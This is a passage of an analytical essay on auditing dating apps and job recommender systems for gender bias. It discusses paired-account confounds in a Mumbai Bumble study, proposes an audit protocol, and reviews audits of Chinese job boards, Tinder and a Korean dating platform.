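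### Confounds and effect modifiers

A confound is something other than declared gender that differs between the accounts being compared and affects which profiles the app shows them. An effect modifier changes the size of the gender effect but can't create a gap where there is none.

Whether age is a confound depends on which accounts the auditor compares. If one account belongs to a 22-year-old man and the other to a 35-year-old non-binary person, age is a confound because other users set age limits, which give the two accounts different eligible pools. If the 22-year-old runs both accounts, age can't explain a difference between them.

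Age could still change the size of the difference. In the imagined city with random ranking, a fifth of the women open to men excluded non-binary people, which lowered women's share of the non-binary account's pool by 5.6 points. If two-fifths did, the drop would be 12.5 points. If older women excluded non-binary people twice as often as younger women, audits of the two age groups would correctly report very different gaps.

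Pairing controls for personal differences only in comparisons between one person's two accounts. The Mumbai finding that Bumble showed men more often to women than to men comes from comparing different people, two of each gender. Any difference in their ages or habits could have contributed to it.

The averages for non-binary accounts may have the same problem, because one participant was non-binary and may have had no binary account to pair with. Suppose two men each see 12% women on both of their accounts, and the non-binary participant sees 3% on an account that appears in men's searches. The two accounts declared as male average 12%, and the three declared as non-binary average 9%. This produces a 3-point gap even though nobody's queue changed with declared gender. Averaging the differences between each person's paired accounts avoids the error.

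### How the four factors affect a pair

Age stays the same within a pair if both accounts give the same date of birth and have the same age range, unless the participant has a birthday between running the two accounts. Someone who turns 25 in that time no longer appears in searches with a maximum age of 24. Otherwise, age only limits how far the results apply. Kalra chose people aged 18 to 24 because they are Bumble's main users in cities like Mumbai, so the audit provides no evidence about a 40-year-old's queue.

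City also affects both accounts in the same way, provided they use the same location. It affects how many people use the app, the mix of men and women, and probably how many users exclude non-binary people. The Mumbai documents are unclear about whether both accounts used the same location. The paper says the researchers set the profiles in Mumbai, while the thesis says they recruited participants there. Anyone who lived elsewhere would have had to move both profiles to Mumbai in the same way.

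Smaller differences in location could matter too. Distance is the most important factor in the dating app Lovoo's grid of nearby people, according to Lovoo's *Use of recommendation systems*. Bumble checks whether users have recently opened the app at a university, to tailor the app to students and improve their chances of finding connections. A participant who used one account on campus and the other at home might therefore count as a student on only one of them.

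Kalra and colleagues don't define technological literacy, but it probably affects recommendations through how people set up and use their accounts. For example, Facebook Dating can filter out incomplete profiles, according to Meta, and Hinge may treat a quick skip as a lack of interest. Someone who fills in every field and swipes slowly could therefore get different recommendations from someone who doesn't.

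Both accounts in a pair belong to the same person, which removes much of this variation. But participants may learn more about the app as they use it. One might notice Bumble's option to exclude near misses halfway through using the first account, then switch it on from the start on the second. Technological literacy would then be a confound, and an auditor who compared only the finished profiles would miss it. Other users' technological literacy is instead an effect modifier, because people who know the app's filters well can more easily exclude non-binary profiles.

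The participant's approach to dating apps is the hardest of the four to control, because declaring a different gender may change it. A man might take less interest in an account that doesn't represent him, or he might like more men's profiles out of curiosity. The app would then respond to his behaviour, and the audit would record the result as an effect of gender.

Behaviour can have a large effect on recommendations. The TikTok program built by Le and colleagues doubled the target content in its feed. If swiping could double the share of women a dating app recommended, from 10% to 20%, the gap would be larger than any Kalra reported. An ordinary tester would probably have less influence, since the program was designed to steer the feed.

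Whether to control for other users' behaviour depends on what the auditor wants to know. If women like the non-binary account less often and the app moves it down their queues, this is a real consequence of declaring oneself non-binary. An auditor studying what users experience should include it, while one studying how the app ranks a profile before anyone has reacted should measure as early as possible.

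### What identical profiles leave uncontrolled

Two accounts with the same photos and text can still differ in their history, timing and the phone they run on. Kalra's claim that any differences in results could be attributed directly to gender depends on these being the same too.

The participants were current or former Bumble users, but Kalra and colleagues don't say whether anyone kept an existing account for one of the two profiles. If a man compared his year-old account with a new non-binary one, the app would have had far more information about the first. Declared gender might also matter most in the first few minutes, when the app has little information besides sign-up details.

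The order in which participants use the accounts matters even if both accounts are new. A participant who always uses the binary account first will be more experienced, and perhaps more bored, when using the second. Creating both accounts in one sitting and alternating between them while swiping removes most of this difference. Tossing a coin to decide which account goes first keeps the remaining difference from consistently favouring one account type.

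The researchers' ethical precautions could also have affected the comparison. Kalra suggested labelling the fake profiles with a clear disclaimer that they were part of a study. If only the non-binary accounts carried it, other users would have had a second reason to treat those accounts differently. Kalra also planned to discard the data of anyone who matched with a test account and refused consent. If an account saw 30 women among 260 profiles, and five of those women matched and refused, the recorded share of women would drop from 11.5% to 9.8%. The thesis doesn't report whether any profile carried a disclaimer or whether anyone refused.

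Using the same photos on two accounts makes the profiles comparable, but it also makes them look suspicious. Bumble keeps the facial scans of people who verify their photos, so it could recognise a second account, although its policy doesn't mention lowering the rank of duplicates. Other users could also recognise the photos. For example, a woman who has already passed on a man's profile may report the matching non-binary profile as a fake. A block on Bumble may also extend to the participant's accounts on its sister app, Badoo.

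The two accounts also compete for the attention of the same people, and the longer they run, the more people see both. If each account reaches a random half of the women in the pool over two weeks, a quarter see both. If each reaches a random 5% in one evening, one in 400 does. Running the accounts weeks apart wouldn't prevent the overlap, since people may remember the first one, and it would bring back the problem of order. A short, simultaneous run is a better compromise. With enough participants, an auditor could instead give each person one account and assign its gender at random, but differences between people would make the estimate less precise.

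Timing can create a gap within a single day on apps that, like Tinder, favour people who are active at the same time. If women are 14% of active users at eight in the evening but 8% at one in the morning, two paired accounts run at different hours could show a 6-point gap for that reason alone.

Devices are harder to match than hours. Bumble collects each device's identifier, model and operating system, and its web and mobile versions handled non-binary users differently at the time of the second Mumbai test. Ulloa and colleagues found that Google detected their search bots more often in Chrome than in Firefox. They recommend rotating machines between search engines so that the effect of an internet address isn't mistaken for the effect of an engine. A dating-app auditor can similarly use matching phones and randomly assign the non-binary account to one of them.

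Auditors should also record the app version, because the company may change it during the study. According to ABC News, Bumble tests new features on its users, as it did before ending the women-first rule. Begeek's *Bumble prépare l'après-swipe et mise enfin sur les rencontres IRL* (2026) reported in August that Bumble also plans a main app without swiping. Auditors would then have to count the profiles shown on the screen instead of the profiles swiped.

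| Threat | How it could create a false gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The tester is more experienced or more tired on the second account | Run both at once and toss a coin for which to create first |
| Account age | The app knows more about the older account | Create two new accounts in one sitting |
| Settings | The tester discovers an option on one account only | Follow a written list and take screenshots |
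| Location | The accounts are near different people | Set up and use both in the same place |
| Duplicate photos | Bumble or another user flags one account | Keep the run short and report every block by declared gender |
| Competition between twins | People who have seen one account react differently to the other | Keep the run short |
| Time of day | Different people are active | Swipe on both accounts at the same hour |
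| Device and app version | The app treats one phone or version differently | Use matching, reset phones and assign them at random |
| Company trials | One account receives an experimental feature | Use many pairs, including control pairs |
| Small pool | One account runs out sooner and gets people outside its filters | Stop well before either queue runs out |
| The tester's swipes | The app learns different tastes from each account | Use a scripted rule and record the early profiles separately |

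The Mumbai researchers may have used several of these controls without reporting them. But the audit as published supports a weaker claim than Kalra's, which is that average results differed between binary and non-binary accounts and that declared gender is one of several possible reasons.

### Choosing how to swipe

The simplest scripted rule is to pass on everyone. Dürnberger and Springer (2022) did nearly this in *Wanna See My Dog Pic?*, which counted the animals in Tinder photos in Vienna and Tokyo. They set up eight research profiles and examined 300 users' profiles with each, without liking anyone or answering likes. All eight used the same photo of Vienna's cathedral, to avoid giving other users false expectations.

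Passing on everyone prevents matches, so nobody starts a conversation with a test account, and the tester's taste can't affect the swipes. But this behaviour is unusual. Hinge gets little information from people who like hardly anyone, so testers who follow this rule can't see how a queue develops for someone who uses the app normally. Using a photo of a building on the profile avoids showing the same face twice, but it is also unusual. Few people are likely to like it, and it would fail Bumble's photo verification.

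A more realistic rule is to like a random tenth of profiles. The auditor picks the positions at random in advance, such as 4, 17 and 23, and the tester likes whoever appears at those positions on both accounts. The tester still doesn't choose whom to like, but the app receives some likes to learn from.

Once the two accounts' queues differ, no rule for how testers respond to profiles can keep the app's information about the accounts identical. If one account sees 20 women and the other sees 10, a tester who passes on everyone rejects twice as many women on the first. The app might then show that account fewer women, which would shrink the original gap. If the tester follows a rule of liking people instead, the gap might grow. In either case, the original difference came from the app, other users or chance, not the tester.

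Auditors can avoid this feedback by recording what the app shows before anyone swipes. That works well on a grid like Lovoo's, which displays many people at once, but a swipe app shows only one profile before the first swipe. Even with 36 pairs, the gap in women's share of those first profiles would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points if women were 10% of them. The first 20 or so profiles on each account are a reasonable substitute.

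### One city or several

Mumbai's large population is the most convincing reason Kalra and colleagues gave for choosing the city. A large pool of users takes longer to run out, and two accounts with the same face are less likely to meet the same people.

Mumbai's varied dating preferences and tech-savvy users are weaker reasons for choosing the city. A varied population lets researchers study many kinds of user, but five participants can't represent much of that variety. Comfort with technology might make participants more consistent, but it could also make Mumbai unusual if other users there know more about the app's filters and exclude people more often. Attitudes also differ between cities. Kalra and colleagues note that acceptance of different gender identities varies in India, and one of the thesis's stated aims was to learn how users' perceptions of Bumble vary between cities, which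 an audit of one city can't show.

Adding a second city doesn't reveal why the results differ. Dürnberger and Springer found animals on 17.6% of profiles in Vienna and 13.5% in Tokyo. But the Viennese users were also older (28.6 years on average, compared with 27.0), and older users were more likely to show animals. Age could therefore explain some of the difference between the cities, so they put city and age into the same statistical model to separate their effects. A gender audit can make this easier by recruiting the same age groups in every city.

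Comparing cities also takes many more participants than measuring one overall gap. If an auditor divides a fixed number of pairs equally between two cities, the difference between the cities' gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap. Estimating that difference as precisely as the average would take four times as many pairs.

Participants in small cities also face a greater personal risk. Kalra and colleagues describe coming out as a difficult choice in India. A participant who uses their own photo on a profile that lists them as non-binary is more likely to be seen by a relative or colleague in a small city, whether or not the declaration is true. One large city is therefore a sensible place for a first test. To make claims about Bumble in India as a whole, researchers need to test several cities, including some less like Mumbai.

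### A worked protocol

The following protocol would test whether declaring oneself non-binary changes a new user's queue. It would use 48 people and 96 accounts, though these numbers are a suggestion. An ethics board would have to approve the deception.

1. Choose three cities, such as Mumbai, another large city and a smaller one. In each, recruit four men and four women aged 18 to 24, and four men and four women aged 30 to 36. This gives 12 groups of four people. Run a pilot account in each city to check that the queue holds at least 200 profiles with the planned settings.
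2. In each group, choose three people at random to run a gender pair, in which one account declares the person's own gender and the other declares non-binary. The fourth runs a control pair, with the person's own gender on both accounts. There are then 36 gender pairs and 12 control pairs.
3. Spread the work over four evenings, two Tuesdays and two Saturdays. One person from each group takes part each evening, so the auditor doesn't test one city or age group earlier than another.
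4. At 7 p.m., give each participant two reset phones of the same model, with the same app version and new phone numbers. Toss a coin to decide which phone runs the non-binary account, and another to decide which account to create first. For a control pair, use the coins to label the accounts A and B and set the order.
5. Fill in both profiles from a written list. Set both accounts to see everyone, with the same age and distance limits, and verify the photos on both or on neither. If the app asks whether a non-binary account should appear in men's or women's searches, choose the participant's own gender.
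6. From 8 p.m., pass on one profile on each phone every ten seconds until each account has seen 100. This takes about 17 minutes. Record both screens, then delete the accounts.
7. Have someone who doesn't know which account is which count the men, women and non-binary people in the recordings.

If Bumble blocks an account before it reaches 100 profiles, the auditor should replace the whole pair and report the block. Dropping these pairs without reporting them could hide a serious disadvantage if non-binary accounts were blocked more often.

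The main comparison uses one number per gender pair. For a man, it is the share of women among the recommendations to his own account minus their share on the non-binary account. For a woman, it is the same difference for the share of men. The auditor averages the 36 differences and applies a permutation test, using the control pairs to measure background variation.

If the rarer gender makes up about 10% of profiles, the design should detect an average gap of about 2.8 points with ρ = 0.01, or 4.8 points with ρ = 0.05. That would be enough to detect both gaps on Bumble's web version if Kalra and colleagues reported them in percentage points. If the 9.1% gap was relative, it was only about 0.9 points, and detecting it would take about 350 to 1,000 pairs.

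Results for separate cities and ages would be exploratory. With 12 gender pairs in each city, the audit could reliably detect a difference between two cities' gaps only if they differed by at least about 7 to 12 points. The auditor should still publish the counts for every account so that later studies can add to them.

The main result would describe a new account's first 100 profiles and combine the effects of other users' filters with those of the ranking. To see what happens as the app learns, the auditor could keep some pairs running for another week and like a random tenth of profiles, at the same positions for both accounts. These accounts would produce matches, and the participants would have to tell each match about the research, as Kalra and colleagues planned to do. More people would also see both accounts in a pair, so the auditor should analyse the extra week separately.

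## A larger paired audit: gender in Chinese job recommendations

On job boards, as on dating apps, a recommendation succeeds only if both sides are interested. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited the four largest boards in China with 2,240 fictitious job seekers, more than 200 times the number of accounts in the Mumbai audit. They asked whether the boards recommend different jobs to men and women with the same qualifications, and what information produces any difference. They ran the experiment in 2020 and 2021, so the results describe the boards' systems at that time.

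### 1,120 pairs of job seekers

Each pair consisted of a man's and a woman's profile with the same education, work history, current wage and job goals. Only the declared gender and the name differed. The results therefore measure the combined effect of declared gender and name, although Zhang and Kuhn think the boards had little reason to guess gender from names when users had to state it. All four boards offered only "male" and "female", so the study has no non-binary profiles.

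On each board, the researchers created a male-female pair for every combination of 35 job types, four cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou) and two age groups. The younger workers were 25 or 26 with three years' experience, and the older ones were 35 or 36 with 13 years'. That makes 35 × 4 × 2 = 280 pairs per board and 1,120 in total. Both members of a pair looked for work in their current city, industry and occupation.

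If a board blocked one profile, the researchers stopped using its twin as well. About 1% of the 179,200 planned recommendations are missing, and the researchers report that the losses were unrelated to gender.

### Readings before and after each action

The two accounts in a pair logged in at the same moment and published their profiles. The researchers immediately recorded the jobs at the top of each list, before there were any clicks from either account and before recruiters had time to find the profiles. They call this measurement Round 0.

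Two weeks later, both profiles logged in again. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations, applied to all ten jobs, refreshed the page and recorded the new top ten. They repeated this twice more, at two-week intervals. Each profile applied to 30 jobs and contributed up to 80 recommendations to the main analysis, 20 from Round 0 and 60 from the later rounds. The total came to 177,320 recommendations of 81,231 different job ads.

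Always applying to the top ten jobs kept the researchers' own choices out of the experiment. The two profiles could still apply to different jobs, because the man's top ten could include jobs missing from the woman's, and these early differences could affect later lists. The results therefore apply to people who follow a job board's recommendations. A woman who ignored stereotyped recommendations might have received fewer of them later.

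### The set difference rate

Zhang and Kuhn's basic measure is the set difference rate, the fraction of one list that is missing from the other. If each list has N jobs, of which M appear only on the man's list and F only on the woman's, then

set difference rate = (M + F) / 2N = M/N = F/N

M and F are equal because the lists are the same length and each shared job appears in both. If two lists of ten share nine jobs, each has one job of its own and the rate is 10%.

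Over the whole experiment, 12.4% of the jobs recommended to a man were not recommended to his female twin. This rate ranged from 8.1% on one board to 15.7% on another, but it was 12.4% in all four cities and nearly the same for younger workers (12.6%) as for older ones (12.2%).

The set difference rate ignores order. When the researchers compared the lists position by position, 61.3% of positions held different jobs. That measure can make similar lists look very different. For example, the lists A, B, C, D and X, A, B, C share three of their four jobs, but no position matches.

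Neither measure shows who received the better jobs, or even that gender caused the difference. Two identical men might also receive different lists, because new jobs keep arriving and boards may deliberately spread applicants across vacancies. Zhang and Kuhn ran no control pairs, so they couldn't measure this background difference directly. In the August 2024 version of *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, they argued that chance could account for a rate of at most 7.34%, the figure for the top 20 jobs in Round 0, because gender explained part of that figure. This limit applies only to Round 0, since two identical men's lists could differ more later if recruiters noticed only one of them.

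Their evidence of a gender effect comes instead from the content of the unshared jobs. If the lists differed only by chance, the better-paid job would be on the man's list in some pairs and on the woman's in others, so the pay differences should roughly cancel out over 1,120 pairs.

### Two headlines from the same data

Among jobs that only one member of a pair saw, those shown to men advertised wages 3,118 yuan (1.54%) a year higher and asked for 7.19% more experience. Of the 172 words and phrases the researchers tracked in the ads, 36 were significantly more common in the women's jobs, including "patient", "careful" and "flexible". Another 22 were more common in the men's, including "leadership", "overtime" and "night work". The share of ads that mentioned the applicant's figure was 18 percentage points higher among the women's unshared jobs than among the men's.

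Zhang and Kuhn gave each ad's wording a single score using four outside sources: published word lists, a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a survey on a Chinese platform, and ChatGPT. A word scores one point for each source that classes it as stereotypically female. "Patient" scores 4, "careful" 2 and "flexible" 1, so an ad with all three words scores 7. They then expressed the scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much ads typically vary. On this index, the women's unshared jobs had 0.576 standard deviations more stereotypically female content than the men's.

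The abstract of the August 2024 version gives this figure, rounded to 0.58. The abstract of the November 2025 version gives 0.07, although the data are the same. The earlier number compares only the jobs that one member of a pair saw, while the later one averages over every job recommended. Shared jobs are the same for both profiles, so they add a gap of zero:

gap across all jobs = set difference rate × gap among unshared jobs

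For female wording, this gives 0.124 × 0.576 = 0.071. For wages, it gives 0.124 × 1.54% = 0.19%, which the paper rounds to 0.2%.

| Difference between the lists | Unshared jobs only | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher wages in men's jobs | 1.54% | 0.2% |
| More experience required in men's jobs | 7.19% | 0.9% |
| More stereotypically female wording in women's jobs | 0.576 standard deviations | 0.07 |
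| More stereotypically male wording in men's jobs | 0.132 standard deviations | 0.016 |

Both columns are correct, but the left-hand one covers only the jobs that would change if a woman declared herself a man, while the right-hand one covers her whole list. Nearly nine in ten of her jobs would stay the same, so a reader who saw only the 0.58 might wrongly think that men and women were shown entirely different jobs. A reader who saw only the 0.07 could miss how stereotyped the unshared jobs were.

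The wording gap also depends on which words go into the index. Zhang and Kuhn used only the 58 words they had already found to be unevenly distributed in the same data, which tends to enlarge the gap. When they used all 172 words, the gap among unshared jobs fell from 0.576 to 0.408, which would be about 0.05 across all jobs. The 0.408 gap is still far larger than the wage gap among unshared jobs, which is 0.027 standard deviations.

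Clustering is a smaller problem here than in Mumbai because the data come from many accounts with only about ten unshared jobs each. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of about 1.4, compared with 13.9 in Mumbai. The published wage gap is about 3.0 standard errors from zero. If the published standard error treats every job as independent, correcting it for this design effect would still leave the gap about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

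### Separating a profile's content from later behaviour

In an early version of the paper, Zhang (2021) listed three possible drivers of the gender gap: matching on content, recruiters' behaviour, and collaborative filtering, which recommends jobs that a user's fellow applicants applied for. The rounds help separate them because each kind of information becomes available at a different time. The table gives the set difference rate for the top ten jobs at each reading.

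| Reading | Latest change before the reading | Set difference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | The profiles have just gone live | 9.74% |
| Round 1, before applying | Recruiters have had two weeks to view them | 12.15% |
| Round 1, after applying | First ten applications | 12.90% |
| Round 2, before applying | Two more weeks for recruiters to react | 13.98% |
| Round 2, after applying | Ten more applications | 15.15% |
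| Round 3, before applying | Two more weeks for recruiters to react | 16.35% |
| Round 3, after applying | Last ten applications | 17.60% |

In Round 0, the boards had no information about the new users beyond their profiles. The women's unshared jobs already had 0.549 standard deviations more female wording than the men's, and the men's already asked for more experience. Since the twins differed only in gender and name, Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards were using declared gender, which Chinese rules allowed. A board could have matched the profile with job ads directly, or found similar existing users and recommended the jobs they had applied for, so content matching can reproduce other people's past behaviour. Comparing the rounds isolates only the effects of what the new user and the recruiters do after the profile goes live.

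It is less clear whether this use of gender is unfair. The profiles stated no preferences about working hours or travel, so the boards were in effect inferring them from gender. Zhang and Kuhn point out that this helps women with typical preferences find suitable jobs quickly, but makes the search harder for workers with atypical preferences. They suggest that boards ask users more about what they want.

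Recruiters' reactions probably account for some of the later growth. The set difference rate rose by 2.4 points between Round 0 and the next reading, the largest single increase, even though the profiles had done nothing in between. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also had less similar lists afterwards, with about 0.1 more unshared jobs per 100 for each extra view. But the researchers didn't control who received the views, and an occupation with many vacancies could produce both more views and less overlap. Comparing pairs within the same job type and board weakened the association by about 40% but didn't remove it.

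The effect of users' own applications is the hardest to establish. The cleanest test compares the lists just before and just after each batch of ten applications, seconds apart, so recruiters had no time to respond. The average set difference rate rose from 14.0% to 15.1%, but the gap in female wording across all jobs barely changed (0.083 to 0.088 standard deviations, p = 0.61). That gap grew over the following weeks, which could be due to the applications, to recruiters' reactions to them, or to both. In 2024 Zhang and Kuhn reported "essentially no evidence" that applying to recommended jobs widened the gap in job types, but in 2025 they wrote that this mechanism appears to operate for female wording.

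They attribute essentially all of the gender gap to content matching, because the wording gap among unshared jobs was already 95% as large in Round 0 as over the whole experiment. But unshared jobs became almost twice as common over the six weeks, so the gap in female wording across all jobs grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10. Over half of that final gap arose after Round 0. The gap among unshared jobs stayed about the same, whereas adding a random mix of jobs would have diluted it. For someone who follows a board's recommendations for weeks, later behaviour may matter more than the abstract's "relatively little" suggests, at least for wording.

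### A smaller audit that found no difference

In *Examining potential gender bias in automated-job alerts in the Spanish market*, a paired audit, Martínez, Vinas and Matute (2021) registered eight matched CVs on the job site InfoJobs in March 2019, crossing two genders with two ages and two sectors. Over four weeks, the profiles received 3,438 job offers by automatic alert. The researchers found no significant difference between the male and female profiles in job level, salary or number of permanent contracts.

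Martínez and colleagues also found no difference between 24-year-olds without experience and 38-year-olds with 14 years of it. A personalised system should have treated those two groups differently, so they suspect that the alerts depended on little beyond the sector and area each user had chosen. Without the age comparison, the result could have looked like evidence that the system personalised its alerts but ignored gender.

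The audit was also too small to detect a salary gap like the one in China. Only 883 of the offers in the salary analysis had usable figures. Even if all of them were independent, the smallest gap the study could have reliably detected was about 8%, roughly five times the Chinese gap among unshared jobs and 40 times the gap across all jobs.

The Spanish researchers kept their profiles hidden from employers, so recruiters' reactions couldn't affect the recommendations. Zhang and Kuhn couldn't do this because the Chinese job boards gave no recommendations to unpublished profiles.

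### What a dating-app audit can borrow

The timing of the readings is the most useful part of the Chinese design. An auditor could take a first reading from two new dating accounts, leave both alone for a few days while other users see them, and take a second reading before liking anyone. A gap that appeared between the readings would suggest that other users' reactions had caused it. The auditor could then start liking profiles by a fixed rule to see what the accounts' own behaviour adds to the gap.

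This would be harder to do cleanly on a dating app than on a job board. Even the first measurement would require some swiping, and apps that favour active users might show the idle accounts to fewer people, leaving fewer reactions to measure.

Crossing gender with age and city works equally well on a dating app, but the finding that city hardly mattered may not hold there. Job seekers in Beijing and Shenzhen use the same job boards, whose recommendations depend mainly on job ads rather than on local users' filters.

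Recruiters resemble the other users of a dating app, since their reactions to a profile seem to affect what its owner sees. On the Chinese job boards, the researchers could see how often recruiters had viewed each profile, but a dating app reveals little about who has seen an account. Both kinds of audit also take up other people's time. Zhang and Kuhn call the inconvenience to recruiters negligible, although their profiles sent about 67,000 applications and received about 63,000 views. They note that an audit stopping after Round 0 would involve almost no human contact. Taking only a short first reading of the recommendations would limit contact on a dating app too.

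Zhang and Kuhn's inference that the job boards used gender is harder to apply to dating apps. The boards could have recommended the same accounting job to both twins, so a systematic difference between the lists is evidence that the boards used gender to choose jobs. A dating app has to use gender to apply people's filters, so a similar difference would not show that gender affects the ranking.

The set difference rate is also much less informative when lists overlap little by chance. In the imagined city with random ranking, the man's account had a pool of 178 people, and its non-binary twin had 160 of them. If each account is shown 100 people at random from its pool, the two lists will share about 56, for a set difference rate of 44%. Two identical men's accounts would have about the same rate, even though the non-binary account's pool is missing 18 women. With a pool of 1,000, two identical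 accounts shown 100 people each would share about ten, and the rate would be 90%.

A dating-app auditor therefore needs control pairs to interpret the rate, and a directional measure, such as the share of women, to identify which group is disadvantaged. The choice of denominator matters less when few profiles are shared. If 90% of profiles are unshared, a 10-point gap among them becomes 9 points across all profiles, while at the Chinese rate of 12.4% it would be 1.2 points. The Mumbai percentages count every profile shown, so their closest Chinese counterparts are the 0.2% and 0.07, not the 1.54% and 0.58.

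## What planted profiles, platform records and users' reports add

Paired accounts on a dating app show whom a user sees but not who sees the user. Researchers have studied this by planting profiles and counting the responses, analysing companies' own records, and asking users what they have noticed. None of this work compares binary with non-binary accounts, so it can't confirm or refute the Mumbai result. It does show ways that large differences between men and women can arise, and what an insider could measure.

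### Fourteen profiles on Tinder

In *A First Look at User Activity on Tinder*, Tyson, Perta and colleagues (2016) planted 14 profiles to compare how men and women respond to strangers. Tinder has since changed its ranking and its sign-up checks, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

All the profiles gave their age as 24. Six showed a stock photo of a face, two had no picture, and two had only a notice that Tinder had disabled the account. The other four showed a male or a female volunteer, in either one picture or three. Software retrieved every profile it could find within 100 miles and liked them all, so a match meant the other person had liked the planted profile too.

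| Planted profiles | Likes sent | Matches | Matches per 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men with stock photos | 131,088 | 885 | 0.7 |
| Three women with stock photos | 22,833 | 2,368 | 10.4 |
| Man with no picture | 47,695 | 79 | 0.2 |
| Woman with no picture | 9,554 | 610 | 6.4 |
| Man with "account disabled" notice | 71,207 | 109 | 0.2 |
| Woman with "account disabled" notice | 10,526 | 936 | 8.9 |

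The women's profiles sent fewer likes because Tinder limited accounts that collected matches quickly. The last column allows for this.

The women's profiles with stock photos matched about 15 times as often as the men's. The woman's profile with only a notice did almost as well as those with faces, so many men were evidently liking profiles without much regard for who was on them. The gap therefore can't be read simply as a measure of how attractive men and women find each other. In a survey by the same researchers, a third of the 90 men said they often liked most profiles casually, and none of the 41 women did.

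Men also supplied most of the male test profiles' matches, 86% on average, even though only 12% of the men the software retrieved ever appeared to a male test profile.

Small differences between profiles had large effects on matches. With three pictures instead of one, the female volunteer's matches rose by 38%, while the male volunteer's rose from 234 to 1,568. Adding a short biography to the men's stock profiles raised their average number of matches with women from 16 to 69. If only one of two paired accounts had a biography, that difference could easily outweigh the effect of declared gender.

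The researchers placed the volunteers' profiles in New York, where people were unlikely to know the volunteers, and the rest in London. They compared profiles only within the same city, so that a difference between London and New York wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of an extra photo.

### Why likes are a poor measure of exposure

The number of likes a profile receives is the number of people who saw it multiplied by the fraction who liked it. If an app shows one profile to 4,000 people and 5% like it, the profile gets 200 likes. If the app shows a second profile to 2,000 people and 10% like it, that profile also gets 200. An auditor who counted only likes would find no difference, although the app showed the first profile to twice as many people.

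Tyson and colleagues couldn't tell whether everyone their software liked had seen the planted profile, so they treat their match rates as lower bounds.

An auditor could estimate exposure by recruiting viewers. Suppose 50 volunteers near a pair of test accounts swipe through their own queues and note whether each account appears. If 30 see the man's profile and 18 see its non-binary counterpart, the app has shown the second profile to fewer of them. The auditor would also know the volunteers' filters, and could check whether those who never saw the non-binary profile had filtered it out. This would take many more participants than an ordinary paired audit, but it would measure exposure separately from appeal, which like counts cannot do.

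### The people who respond to a fictitious profile

The Tinder profiles received 8,248 matches with men and 532 with women. About 7% of the men and 21% of the women then sent a message, so roughly 690 people wrote to profiles that would never reply.

Tyson and colleagues went through an ethics review and did not store names, profile pictures or the text of messages. They argue that the harm was trivial because users may like hundreds of profiles a day and many matches never lead to a conversation. This argument is less convincing for people who get few matches. Most of the people who matched with the planted profiles were men, and 59% of the men in the researchers' survey estimated that at most a tenth of their likes led to a match.

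The Mumbai researchers plan to tell each match about the study and ask for consent, which gives matches some control, but only after they have been deceived. Fictitious non-binary profiles need particular care because someone hoping to meet a non-binary person has few to choose from.

Passing on every profile would avoid these problems, but a study of who responds needs the matches.

### How identity checks limit new audits

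In many places, a new user could no longer join Tinder with a stock photo, because its Face Check feature requires a short video selfie, which software compares with the profile photos. According to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), a release from Tinder's owner, the check was compulsory for new users in seven countries and California by October 2025, and the company had already launched it in India. Global Dating Insights reported in *Tinder Rolls Out Mandatory Face Check for New UK Users* (2026) that Tinder extended the requirement to new British users in March 2026. Hinge is also part of a rollout of biometric checks in India, according to Business Standard's *Focus on safety paramount, says Match Group's Senior V-P Yoel Roth* (2026).

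These checks are a problem even for audits that use real people, because pairing accounts means using the same face twice. Face Check detects the same face on several accounts, and Match Group keeps encrypted facial data partly to prevent duplicates.

Giving each participant a single account with a randomly chosen gender would avoid duplicate accounts but require more people. If differences between participants raised the intraclass correlation from 0.05 to 0.10, the audit would need about 132 people with one account each to match the precision of the 36 gender pairs in the worked protocol. An auditor could also ask the company for an exemption, but the company would then know which accounts were part of the test.

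Bumble's verification checks create a different difficulty, because an unverified test account would be missing from the queues of users who choose to see verified profiles, a filter described in Bumble's *Improve your experience*. Bumble offers verification with a government document in 12 countries, including India, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bumble Introduces ID Verification and New Safety Tools for Secure Dating*. The company said that early tests showed a significant increase in matches for verified members, as The Star's *Bumble rolls out ID verification in dating app safety push* (2025) reported. The filter may explain some of that increase. Other users may also trust the badge, or people who verify themselves may be more active.

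### What a Korean platform's records show

Companies can see how often they have shown each profile. Celdir, Cho and Hwang (2024), in *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, obtained such records from a major platform in South Korea. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), gives a detailed account. The data cover 198,857 men and 39,939 women over 15 months.

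Every day the platform sent each user two cards, each showing a photo of a person of the other gender and a few basic facts about them. The user could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the recipient could accept or ignore. Users also rated each person recommended to them from 1 to 5, and the average of the ratings a person received became their attractiveness score.

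Celdir used a regression to relate these scores to how many times the platform recommended each person. Each additional point was associated with 64% more recommendations, after controlling for gender, age, time on the platform, region, religion, smoking and real-name verification. Verification was associated with 27% more recommendations, which supports the advice to verify both accounts in a pair or neither.

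The 64% figure may be too high. Ratings run from 1 to 5, but the lowest average score in the data is 0, which probably means nobody had rated those people. People the platform has rarely recommended are more likely to have no ratings. If those zeros were in the regression, they would produce a link between low scores and few recommendations even on a platform that ignored attractiveness. Repeating the analysis without unrated users would show how much the zeros affect the figure.

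### Why women appeared 22 times as often as men

The regression also showed that the platform recommended women about ten times as often as men whose other characteristics were the same. Celdir attributes this to the shortage of women, and simple arithmetic supports that explanation.

Suppose M men and W women each receive two cards a day. The men's 2M cards all show women, so the average woman appears 2M/W times. The average man appears 2W/M times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives:

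women's appearances / men's appearances = (M/W)²

The platform had about five men for every woman, so the formula predicts a ratio of 25. In the records, men received about 18.3 million cards and women 4.1 million, which works out to about 458 appearances per woman and 21 per man, a ratio of 22. Choosing every card at random could have produced a similar gap.

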